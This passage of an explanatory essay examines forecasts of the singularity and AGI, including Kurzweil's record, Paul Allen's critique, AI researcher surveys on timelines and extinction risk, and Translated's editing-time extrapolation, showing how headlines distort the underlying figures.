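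That article, which was about exaggerated forecasts, contained an embarrassing exaggeration of its own. An editor at *IEEE Spectrum* had inserted the word "foolproof", which Rennie had never used. Kurzweil made much of the word in his response, and the magazine had to publish a note of regret.

Michael Shermer, the sceptic who had complained in 2006 about decades of AI promises, raised a different suspicion in Scientific American's *In the Year 9595*, that religious and technological prophets alike tend to place the great event within their own lifetimes. Whether or not this is true of forecasters in general, the charge is easy to make against Kurzweil. His father died of heart disease in his late fifties, and *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces Kurzweil's interest in future technology to that loss. According to Grossman, Kurzweil was taking up to 200 pills and supplements a day to live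 until the singularity, and hoped to bring his father back.

This is a good reason to check the arithmetic, but it doesn't show that the answer is wrong. Kurzweil was 62 when the cover appeared and would be 97 in 2045, so if he had chosen the date purely for comfort, he would probably have picked an earlier one.

### Paul Allen's objection and Kurzweil's reply

In October 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *MIT Technology Review*. They argued mainly that faster hardware does not produce the software of intelligence, and that software and brain science do not improve along the smooth curves that computer prices follow.

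AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* breaks the argument into steps. To write the software, researchers would have to understand the brain in detail, copy a brain without fully understanding it, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought each of these unlikely by 2045, because scientific understanding advances irregularly, through unexpected discoveries, and runs into what they called a "complexity brake", in which each advance reveals more that needs explaining. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as saying that understanding the brain's structure was "getting harder as we learn more".

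They argued that copying a brain would not avoid the problem, because a scan shows where the parts are but not how they behave. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeated their comparison with birds: a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight. On building intelligence from scratch, they saw no sign that AI research was improving exponentially.

Allen and Greaves, quoted on the reading list *Existential risk from AI*, accepted that a singularity "might one day occur" but thought it would be "a very long time coming". They expected people at the end of the century to still be wondering whether it was near. This forecast was also confident and, like Kurzweil's, came without probabilities. The reading list dates their article to 2021, ten years late, which makes an old dismissal look recent. The Dish made the singularity sound closer than Kurzweil's forecast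 did, telling readers he thought it was "just around the corner" when his date was 34 years away.

Kurzweil (2011) replied in the same magazine within days, in *Kurzweil Responds*. He began by saying that Allen had apparently not read *The Singularity Is Near*, although Allen's title played on it. Allen cited only one of Kurzweil's works, an essay from 2001, and Kurzweil complained that Allen had ignored the book's arguments.

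Kurzweil's example of software progress was a planning problem that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for the remaining 43,000. This shows that software can improve faster than hardware, but only for a single, well-defined type of problem. Researchers also already knew what a solution to it looked like, which nobody could say about general intelligence.

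Kurzweil argued from the size of the genome that the brain's initial design can't be impossibly complicated. The book estimates that human DNA, once compressed, holds only 30 to 100 million bytes of information, and that little more than half of that describes the brain. He concluded that much of the adult brain must consist of patterns repeated many times. But a short set of instructions can be very hard to work out from what it produces, and the genome also relies on a developing body to turn its instructions into a brain.

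AI Impacts concluded that Allen had not offered enough evidence to settle the matter, because slow progress and a long way to go don't show whether the remaining work will take more than 34 years. Judging that would require comparable measurements of progress in AI and brain science. The same criticism applies to the decade that Kurzweil allowed for software.

In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) attacked an assumption that Allen and Kurzweil largely shared. Cannon argued that engineers can model systems they don't understand, so machine intelligence need not wait for a theory of the brain. Cannon had brain scanning in mind, but language models have since supported the argument better than scanning has. The models of the 2020s learned from enormous quantities of text, and their builders had neither a detailed theory of the brain nor a scan to copy. Kurzweil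 remarks in his own book that aircraft don't reproduce the physiology of birds, which would have been a good reply to Allen's comparison but was also a reason to doubt Kurzweil's plan.

### Scoring the earlier predictions

Kurzweil often defended his dates by pointing to his record. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) described life in 2009 in detail, which people could check by 2010. Kurzweil counted 108 predictions and judged 89 "entirely correct" and another 13 "essentially correct", by which he meant that they would come true within a few years. He classed one as simply wrong and said it had been tongue in cheek. In a later count of 147 predictions, reported in 33rd Square's *Ray Kurzweil Defends His Predictions* (2012), he rated 86% correct or essentially correct and 2% wrong.

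For *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013), Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had nine volunteers rate 172 statements from Kurzweil's 1999 book on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group, recruited through a website called Youtopia, gave harsher ratings. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and 105 of the book's statements about 2019.

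| Who scored | Statements | Right or nearly right | Wrong or nearly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 108 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, later count | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2020 | 105 (about 2019) | about 24% | about 65% |

(The remaining answers were "partially correct" in Kurzweil's counts and "cannot decide" in the others.)

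Much of the gap comes from how generously each side read the wording. Kurzweil had predicted that three-dimensional chips would be common by 2009, and defended this by saying that many chips already used vertical stacking. Rennie cited a market survey's forecast that such chips would make up only about a quarter of the memory market, and 6% of the rest, by 2015. Kurzweil had also predicted displays built into eyeglasses. When a blogger questioned this, he replied that some existed and that he had never said they would be common.

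The independent scores also have problems. One volunteer questioned why Armstrong had counted two linked statements as separate predictions. The volunteer had marked Kurzweil wrong for predicting intelligent roads, mainly for long-distance travel, and right for adding that local roads would still be conventional. Many of the predictions also depend on one another, so one mistake about hardware can make several of them wrong. Readers of a rationalist website may not be typical judges either.

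Armstrong thought that even 30% was far better than chance for predictions this specific, and called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". The poor self-assessment matters more when deciding how much to trust the year 2045, because a forecaster who is right less than half the time can still be useful if he says how unsure he is. Kurzweil rated his own predictions as around 90% correct, and gave his later dates without any margin of error.

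One reader of the results thought Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had been much more accurate about software. If that is right, it counts against Allen's objection, but also against the *Time* cover, since immortality depends on biology more than anything else in the forecast.

### The 2029 date in late 2026

Kurzweil kept both dates, 2029 and 2045, in *The Singularity Is Nearer*, published in June 2024. *The Guardian* headlined its interview with his claim that we would expand intelligence "a millionfold by 2045". His qualification to the 2029 date appeared only in the body of the interview, where he said that for a few years afterwards AI might still trail the best humans at a few skills, such as writing Oscar-winning screenplays.

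When Rennie wrote in 2010, neuroscientists and AI researchers were calling Kurzweil's timetable highly unrealistic. Kurzweil had a $20,000 bet with the software pioneer Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass as human by 2029. By late 2026 his date had become fairly ordinary. Demis Hassabis's "two to three years" would mean 2028 or 2029, and the Metaculus median for the first general AI is November 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect AGI much later, with a median of 2050 even assuming it arrives this century, although their definition requires far more than passing as human in conversation.

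The agreement on dates doesn't show that Kurzweil's reasoning was right. He expected researchers to have reverse-engineered the brain by the mid-2020s, and they haven't. If human-level AI does arrive in 2029, he will have been right about the year and the importance of cheap computing, but largely wrong about where the software would come from.

Today's shorter forecasts don't predict 2045 either. Metaculus forecasters expect superintelligence a little over two years after the first weakly general AI, whereas Kurzweil left 16 years between human-level AI and the singularity. The two gaps aren't strictly comparable, because his singularity requires far more than one superintelligent system. Still, people who now expect AGI by 2030 could reasonably think 2045, the year on *Time*'s cover, is late for machines to surpass us.

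## Surveys of AI researchers and the headlines made from them

Surveys are harder for readers to dismiss than one man's estimate, such as Kurzweil's 2045. Since 2012, several teams have asked hundreds or thousands of AI researchers when machines will match or outdo people, which lets reporters write "experts predict" in front of a year. Possibly none of the experts predicted that year, because it is calculated by combining many conflicting answers.

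### How thousands of answers become one year

AI Impacts, led by its co-founder Katja Grace, runs the best-known of these surveys. In October 2023, 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Calculating that year took four steps, each of which lost some information.

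The team asked half the respondents to name the years by which the milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached, and the other half to give the probability that it would be reached within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both formats measure the same belief, but they produced very different answers. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) went back to the raw data. Among people who named years, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years away, while among those who gave a probability for 20 years, the median was only 30%.

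Grace's team didn't know which format was more accurate, so it weighted them equally. On their own, the formats would have given 17 and 34 years, or about 2040 and 2057, but readers who see only "2047" don't learn either date.

Next, the team fitted a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's three points. This type of curve has only two adjustable settings, so it often can't pass through all three. Adamczewski found one respondent who gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but whose fitted curve put the chance at 99.98%. Errors like this made little difference to the combined result, so this step is the least harmful.

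The third step was to average everyone's probability for each year. Suppose three researchers put the chance by 2047 at 95%, 50% and 5%. Their average is 50%, the same as if all three had said 50%. The real respondents disagreed about as widely as the three in this example. When Adamczewski combined their answers with those to a similar question about jobs, a quarter of the individual curves put the chance by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

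The shaded band on the published graph shows how precisely the survey measured the average, though a casual reader could mistake it for the disagreement among respondents. A band covering 95% of the individual curves would fill almost the whole graph.

Finally, the team found the year when the average curve crosses 50%, which is 2047. The same curve crosses 10% in 2027 and, by Adamczewski's calculation, 20% in 2031 and 80% in 2110. A headline that gives only 2047 leaves out the one-in-five chance that the milestone arrives by 2031 and the equal chance that it has not arrived by 2110.

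### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

A decade earlier, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had used a simpler method. They asked people for the years by which they would give "high-level machine intelligence" a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, and took the median answer for each. They defined the term as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports answers from four groups.

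| Group, 2012–2013 | Replies | Response rate | 50% chance by | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 60% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 50% |
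| All | 170 | 31% | 2040 | 75% |

The overall date of 2040 matches the date from only one of the four groups, the people who attended conferences on building general intelligence. They were the largest group and the most likely to reply. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, objected that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts. Walsh's own survey of a broader sample gave median dates of 2061 for AI researchers and 2065 for roboticists.

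Müller and Bostrom also knew that sceptics might refuse to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, told them the questionnaire was biased and "a waste of time". To check whether sceptics were staying away, they pressed 28 people who hadn't replied, and three then answered. Two of the three belonged to the group of most-cited authors, and both expected the milestone earlier than that group's median, but three responses are too few to settle the question.

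The choice of average affected the result even more than the choice of people. The median of the 50% answers was 2040, but the mean was 2081, because respondents could pick any year up to 5000 and some picked very distant ones. The median is the better guide to a typical respondent, but it is the same whether those who expect a later date say 2060 or 4000. People could also tick "never", and Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of both averages. Seven people ticked it for the 50% date and 28 of the 170 for the 90% date. The 90% date of 2075 therefore excludes the respondents who most doubted the milestone, much as Samotsvety's 2164 does.

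The paper says its results should be taken "with some grains of salt" and gives the 50% date as a range, 2040 to 2050, but it concludes more boldly that experts think superintelligence "is likely to come in a few decades". Respondents gave a 75% chance of superintelligence within 30 years of a milestone that they gave only even odds of reaching by 2040. If the chance rises steadily over those 30 years, their answers together imply roughly even odds of superintelligence by about 2070, which was nearly six decades away at the time.

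### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

Grace's first survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), went to researchers who had published at two major machine-learning conferences in 2015. It adapted Müller and Bostrom's definition but made it much more demanding by requiring machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. A later date than 2040 is therefore not evidence that these researchers were more pessimistic about AI.

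Most respondents answered the question about tasks. A smaller group, chosen at random, was instead asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts repeated both questions in 2022 and 2023. The 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares all three surveys.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | All tasks, 10% chance | All tasks, 50% chance | All jobs, 50% chance |
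|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2025 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | About 17% | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

A job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every job. The forecast date for jobs should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later in the 2023 survey and more than 60 years later in all three surveys.

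Taken at face value, the 2023 results give machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2047, but less than a 20% chance of being able to do every job by then. These estimates can't both be right. Different people answered the two questions (1,714 for tasks and 774 for jobs), so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held much the same views.

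In 2016, survey respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia gave even odds that machines would do every task within 30 years, but they gave even odds that a single job, AI researcher, would be automated only within 109 years.

Grace's team doesn't know why the questions about jobs and tasks got different answers. The question about jobs came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request to name one of the last jobs machines would take over. Thinking about particular jobs may remind people how much each one involves. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some people may also have answered when employers *would* automate every job, although the question was when they *could*.

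AI Impacts also asked researchers how much of the way to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. Extending that rate forward gave a median of 19 years, which is closer to the 24 years for all tasks than to the 93 for all jobs. This is weak support for the earlier date, because it assumes constant progress and covers one area of AI at a time.

The date also depended heavily on who answered. In 2016, the overall figure for all tasks was 45 years, but respondents who had studied in Asia gave 30 and those who had studied in North America gave 74. By 2023, the gap between Asia and the rest had shrunk to 11 years.

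Adamczewski proposes combining the answers about tasks and jobs with equal weight, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. For a one-sentence summary, he suggests giving 2048 to 2103 as the period in which experts most expect full automation to become possible. That is better than giving 2047 alone because it includes a range. But averaging two contradictory answers doesn't show which is closer to the truth, and neither question produced the date 2073.

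### What the headlines kept

Adamczewski looked at 20 academic articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave at least one of its two dates for human-level performance. Six gave only the date for tasks, one gave both, and none gave only the date for jobs.

VentureBeat ran the headline "Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks in 20 years". This is better than most headlines about AI forecasts because it keeps both the probability and the milestone. However, it rounds 24 years down to 20 and omits the much later date for jobs. It also omits the condition that science continues undisrupted, though the article includes it.

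PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* loses more. It reduces the range to one year and replaces the 50% with "could", which might mean anything from 5% to 95%. It also changes the milestone, since "human-level" suggests a machine that equals people, while the survey asked about machines that beat human workers at everything and cost less. The article says researchers released the survey "this month" (October 2025), when the journal version appeared. By then the answers were two years old, and the 2047 date had been public since January 2024.

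*Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents Adamczewski's reanalysis of the same answers. The title is fair for readers who had heard only the 2047 estimate. But most of the extra delay comes from adding the question about jobs, so this headline depends on the choice of question just as much as PYMNTS's does. Someone who saw both headlines could easily think that two sets of experts disagreed, though both are based on answers from the same 2,778 people.

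Headlines that dismiss the risk can also lose information. In September 2016 *MIT Technology Review* ran an article by the computer scientist Oren Etzioni under the headline "No, the experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity". It reported a poll sent to 193 Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Etzioni had asked them when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. A researcher who expects it in 50 years can still consider it a threat. Müller and Bostrom had asked about danger, and the most-cited authors they surveyed gave an average probability of 8% to an existential catastrophe and another 13% to an outcome that was bad on balance.

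Reporters could include both dates without much trouble. DailyAI gave the years for a 10% and a 50% chance, for both tasks and jobs, in a few lines.

Media reports can also overstate agreement among researchers. In a profile of Grace for *Time*, Pillay (2024) wrote that researchers' views vary widely but that "they all agree on the need to prioritize AI safety research". In the survey, 70% said society should give such research a higher priority than it does now, which is a large majority but not all.

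AI Impacts has since published results from a 2024 survey as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The subtitle puts the uncertainty first and gives no year, which is unusual for a headline about an AI forecast. AI Impacts calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although its own 2023 survey had 1,198 more respondents.

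### Half of researchers and a 10% chance of extinction

One of the most repeated claims based on these surveys is that half of AI researchers think there is at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction. The closest match in the 2022 survey is a question that AI Impacts asked 162 of the 738 respondents. The median answer was 10%, so at least half of those 162 gave 10% or more.

The question covered "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but only in cases caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. Other respondents saw different wordings.

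| Outcome | Asked in 2022 | Median, 2022 | Asked in 2023 | Median, 2023 | Gave 10% or more, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances | 149 | 5% | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, from human inability to control AI | 162 | 10% | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | Not asked | – | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction | 559 | 5% | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

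The popular version uses the wording that produced the highest median, 10%, and drops "disempowerment". The median on the other questions was 5%. The answers are also inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together, yet respondents' median estimate for it was twice as high.

A sceptical reporter could have written an equally accurate headline from the 2023 AI Impacts survey. It included a question, put to 671 respondents, about how much people's concerns over future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research. About 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". In the same survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones.

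#### Objections and replies

Critics have attacked the extinction figure on several grounds, and Grace answered them in October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. One criticism is that very few people answered the question. This is partly fair for the 2022 question, since a random sample of 162 can miss the true share by about eight percentage points either way. But the sample was small because AI Impacts showed each version to a random subset to keep the survey short, not because people skipped the question. In 2023, more than 95% of respondents answered at least one question about extinction or something similar. That year 661 people saw the wording about losing control, and the median was again 10%.

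Another complaint is that 85% of the researchers contacted in 2023 never took the survey. Grace replies that a 15% response rate is normal or better for a survey of this size. One study of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but its results imply a rate of about 10% for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people. The response rate shows that the survey was competently run, but a survey with a normal response rate can still have a biased sample.

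The more important question is whether worried researchers were more likely to reply. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few people can have quit because of the questions about extinction. Grace's best evidence is that respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median estimate of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment. People with so little interest in the subject are unlikely to have taken the survey to raise the alarm.

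The groups that responded less often differed in their forecasts. Women responded at about two-thirds of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes. People who had studied in Asia also responded less often, but they gave higher probabilities of extinction.

Grace responds to the suspicion that AI Impacts wanted to please funders worried about AI by saying that money for this work has been easy to find, and that much of it went on paying respondents $50 each to reduce bias. Outsiders can't check anyone's motives, but AI Impacts published its questions and registered its analysis plan in advance, which limits how much it could steer the result.

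The hardest objection to answer is that people may not mean 5% when they write it. In a separate study, college graduates estimated the risk of extinction from AI. Those who first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, gave estimates nearly a million times lower than those who didn't. Grace points out that someone who meant one in a million would more naturally write 0% or 1%, and that nobody seems to have repeated the result. She adds that researchers who have thought hardest about the subject give similar or slightly higher figures. These points are reasonable, but the researchers in her survey never saw such examples, so nobody knows how much their answers would have changed.

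Other groups of forecasters have given lower numbers. In a 2022 study cited by Grace and colleagues, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events.

Grace concedes that "extinction" may be a misleading summary. Some respondents wrote about other kinds of catastrophe in their comments, and the survey can't separate literal extinction from permanent loss of power. A defensible version of the claim is that the typical AI researcher sees about a 5% chance that advanced AI will lead to extinction or something comparably bad. That is still an alarming estimate for a profession to give about its own work, and it refutes the idea that nobody in the field is worried.

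### The expert panel of 2026

The surveys led by Grace use a new sample each time. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's founding paper, describes a panel of 339 experts, whose answers the institute compares with those of superforecasters and the general public. Most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the institute as saying it started the project because company leaders and sceptics give conflicting accounts of AI and few studies map the full range of opinion.

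In April and May 2026, the experts gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, their median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave a median of 2047 on the same assumption. Without it, the experts' chances are roughly 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065.

The condition is met only when more than half of the panellists agree that AGI exists under the institute's definition. If a suitable system appeared in 2035 and the panel argued about it until 2040, the condition would be met in 2040. Forecasters therefore don't have to settle what AGI "really" is, but their forecasts depend partly on how quickly the panel agrees.

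The panel's 2050 forecast and the 2047 forecast from Grace's 2023 survey are for different milestones, so the later date doesn't show that experts have become slightly more cautious. The panel's milestone leaves out physical work and allows the machine to cost up to five times as much as a person. Both differences should make it easier to reach than Grace's milestone, which requires machines to beat people at every task for less money. The panel also includes economists and policy researchers, while Grace surveyed people who had published AI research.

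Self-selected groups can differ much more. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of volunteers, many of them junior AI professionals. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Pooling such groups into one figure, as the technology research firm AIMultiple has done with several surveys, hides which kind of expert made the forecasts.

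Some of the panel's other forecasts already looked too slow while the survey was open. The median forecast was that, by the end of 2026, an AI would complete software tasks that take a skilled person up to 3.4 hours, with 80% success. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the AI evaluation group METR published a result of 3.1 hours. This is a reason not to assume that experts will still give 2050 as the date for AGI in December 2026, though it doesn't show that 2050 is too late.

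#### How the panel's results are summarised

Even the Forecasting Research Institute's own summary omits the condition from its heading, which gives 2050 as the experts' median date for AGI. The paragraph underneath includes the condition, but a reporter who copied only the heading would turn a roughly 40% chance of AGI by 2050 into an apparent 50%. The title, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, could also suggest that the panel had moved its date for AGI, but the post gives no earlier AGI date for comparison. The institute's staff had previously asked about the size of AI's effect on society by 2040.

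The institute had a similar problem with the panel's first report. It had given panellists three scenarios for AI in 2030, with slow, moderate or rapid progress, and asked what share of the panel would say each one best matched events. The report then presented the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised the question for offering no "none of these" option, and readers there then challenged how the results were reported. In November 2025 the institute corrected the wording to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose a given scenario.

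Good Judgment, a company that recruits superforecasters, made a related complaint about the panel's fifth wave. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that the institute's blog post, which most people would read instead of the full report, made superforecasters sound "bullish" about AI beating them at forecasting and left out qualifications that were in the report. The company has a commercial interest in how superforecasters compare with AI, but other summaries have lost qualifications in the same way.

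The panel's ninth wave, later in 2026, covered catastrophes. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes one question about events that kill more than 10% of the world's population and another about events on that scale that AI directly causes. A death toll is much easier to report accurately than "extremely bad", though a headline would still be wrong to call this one extinction.

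## Two company studies reported as scientific findings

Companies have also produced singularity dates, usually while promoting something else, whereas Grace's team set out to learn what AI researchers expect. Reporters have credited the companies' dates to "scientists" or "researchers" in much the same way. In 2022 Translated, a translation company in Rome, announced that it had measured how fast AI was approaching the singularity. In 2025 a British newspaper took an "exact date" from a web page where the technology research firm AIMultiple had collected 8,590 predictions.

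### Timing translators at work

Many of Translated's freelancers correct machine-translated drafts. Translated's *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI* explains how the company times this work. Its measure, "Time to Edit", is the total time a professional spends checking and correcting a passage, divided by the number of words in the passage. A 20-word sentence that takes a minute to check and correct scores three seconds per word.

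Timing translators as they correct a machine's translation is a sensible way to judge its quality. The usual automated scores compare texts, for instance by counting the changes needed to correct the machine's version. But a translator can take some time to work out a single wrong character, so editing time measures the effort better than the number of changes does.

The company had records of more than 2 billion edits, made by 136,000 freelancers in Matecat, an editing program it had helped to develop. It used only translations into English, French, German, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, six languages that machines already handled well. It then left out:

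- sentences that the translator did not change
- sentences that took more than ten seconds per word, which suggested an interruption or unusual difficulty
- conversions between variants of one language, such as British and American English
- jobs for large customers, whose customised systems did far better than average

The 2 billion edits are the total before these exclusions, and the company doesn't give the number that remained.

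TNW's *AI translation firm unveils 'world-first' timeline to singularity* (2023) reported that the average fell from about 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 to about 2 seconds by 2022. The target is 1 second per word, the time a top translator takes to check a colleague's work when it needs no corrections.

### Redoing the extrapolation

A fall from 3.5 seconds to 2 in seven years is about 0.21 seconds a year. At that rate, the remaining one-second fall would take another 4.7 years, and machine translation would reach the target in 2027. TNW's January 2023 article gives "around five years". Translated's press release, *The Speed of Progress Towards Singularity in AI* (2022), gives "about six years" from December 2022, or late 2028.

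Rounding could account for much of the difference. If the 2022 average was really 2.1 seconds, the yearly fall shrinks to 0.2 seconds and the remaining gap grows to 1.1 seconds, so the wait becomes five and a half years.

A larger discrepancy appears in *Research from Translated projects that MT is nearing human-like levels of performance*, an article in the trade magazine *MultiLingual*. It puts the average at just over 2 seconds and the yearly fall at a little more than a tenth of a second. At that rate, the target would be about ten years away, but the article expects machine translation to reach it in 2027 or 2028.

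| Average in 2022 | Yearly fall | Years to reach 1 second | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 seconds | 0.21 seconds | 4.7 | 2027 |
| 2.1 seconds | 0.20 seconds | 5.5 | 2028 |
| 2.0 seconds | 0.10 seconds | 10 | 2032 |

MultiLingual probably got the yearly rate wrong. The same article puts the 2017 average at around three seconds, which implies a fall of nearly 0.2 seconds a year. But a reader who relied on the printed rate would get a date four or five years later than the printed one.

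All these calculations assume that the trend stays linear. A straight line would reach zero editing time in about 2032, which is impossible because checking a sentence requires reading it. The trend must therefore flatten at some point, and Translated assumes that this won't happen before editing time reaches one second.

The company's own explanation of the trend is a reason to doubt this. The company suspects that each step towards human quality takes exponentially more resources than the last, and that computing power, data and better algorithms have so far grown fast enough to keep the line straight. The forecast date depends on that growth continuing. In *The approaching singularity*, an interview in MultiLingual, CEO Marco Trombetti said it was hard to predict when the moment would come and that the last stretch might take more years.

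### The sentences that needed no editing

Translated removed unedited sentences from its data because they "don't provide information" about editing time. But these are the sentences the machine got right, so as the machine improves, more of them drop out and the average comes to depend on the sentences it still gets wrong.

Suppose translators spend one second per word on sentences they accept unchanged and two seconds per word on sentences they correct. If each group contains half the words, the average is 1.5 seconds per word. The company's graph would show 2, because it leaves out the unchanged sentences, and it would have no data to plot for a machine that never made a mistake.

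The one-second target is the time needed to check a text with no errors, but every sentence in the data had at least one edit. The average time for those sentences might therefore never fall to one second, even if the machine's work as a whole became as good as a colleague's.

This exclusion and the omission of the large customers probably made the machines look worse than they were. There is no sign that Translated chose its rules to make its products look better. But the one-second line doesn't mark the moment the company says it does, so a date based on it could be wrong even if the trend holds.

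The problem has since become more serious. In July, Translated announced a new model, Lara 3. *The world's most reliable AI translator* (Translated, 2026) reports that professional translators rated 82% of Lara 3's output perfect across 21 languages. If working translators left such text unedited, the 2022 rules would discard most of it.

### From editing time to the singularity

Translated uses "singularity" for the point at which professionals would spend no longer checking a machine's translation than a colleague's. The company called this the "singularity in translation" in its press release, and Trombetti called it the "language singularity" when speaking to MultiLingual. But the company also announced that it had, for the first time in history, quantified the approach of "the singularity in artificial intelligence", so reporters who left out the reference to translation were following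 its lead.

The company connects the two events by citing the opinion of unnamed "AI researchers". On its website, it says many of them believe that solving translation is the closest thing to producing AGI. In the press release, it says they believe that solving translation is *equivalent* to producing AGI. The claim had therefore grown stronger before any journalist reported it.

Sciencing's *We Have No Idea What Happens After Technological Singularity* objects that software that translates as well as a person is still narrow AI, because it does only one job. Trombetti's best answer, from the TNW interview, is that machine translation is "a good predictor of what is coming next in AI". Engineers tested the Transformer, the design behind OpenAI's GPT models, on translation about a year before the first of those models appeared. This suggests that useful techniques may show up in translation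 early, but it doesn't show how to convert seconds per word into a date for AGI.

Trombetti's other remarks describe a much smaller event. He told TNW that the singularity would come within the decade "at least for the top 10 languages in a context of average complexity". He said it had already happened in some fields and a few languages, and might never come for some rare languages. Vinge and Kurzweil wrote about a change in the whole of civilisation, which could hardly happen in some languages and fields but not others.

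The company also says on its web page that "machines won't ever replace humans" and predicts that requests for professional translation will increase at least tenfold. Few people who expected superintelligence by 2028 would predict such an increase.

The company did show that in 2022 professionals spent about 43% less time per word correcting machine output than in 2015, for six well-supported languages. That is useful to anyone who buys, sells or produces translations. Some of the gain may have come from improvements to the editing program, although the company judged that effect negligible. Translators also switched from Google's engine to the company's own ModernMT, so the trend doesn't follow a single system. With those reservations, MultiLingual's headline about translation "nearing human-like levels" was a fair summary of the data.

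### Seven years, then four

Most of the coverage used "singularity" to mean machine superintelligence. TNW put "world-first" in quotation marks and called the definition of singularity questionable, but a week later the popular science site IFLScience published a simpler account. Its headline, preserved in a Lifeboat Foundation repost, was *Artificial Intelligence May Hit The Singularity Within 7 Years, Researchers Claim*. The headline does not indicate that the researchers worked for a translation company or that their data were about editing.

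*Popular Mechanics* ran the headline "Humanity May Reach Singularity Within Just 7 Years, Trend Shows". Futurism's *Startup predicts year technological singularity* described the company's staff as "a group of Italian AI scientists", though the writer was not convinced that one translation measure was enough to predict a singularity by 2030. Mindplex's *Researchers claim that artificial intelligence may reach the Singularity* repeated the seven-year forecast in early February 2023.

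The press release had given a figure of six years. Trombetti had also told TNW "within this decade", and the decade had seven years left in January 2023, which may explain the extra year.

| Published | Wait given | Date it implies |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022, Translated's press release | About 6 years | Late 2028 |
| January 2023, TNW | Around 5 years | 2028 |
| January 2023, IFLScience | Within 7 years | By January 2030 |
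| March 2024, Hambleton | "Just 7 years" | By March 2031 |
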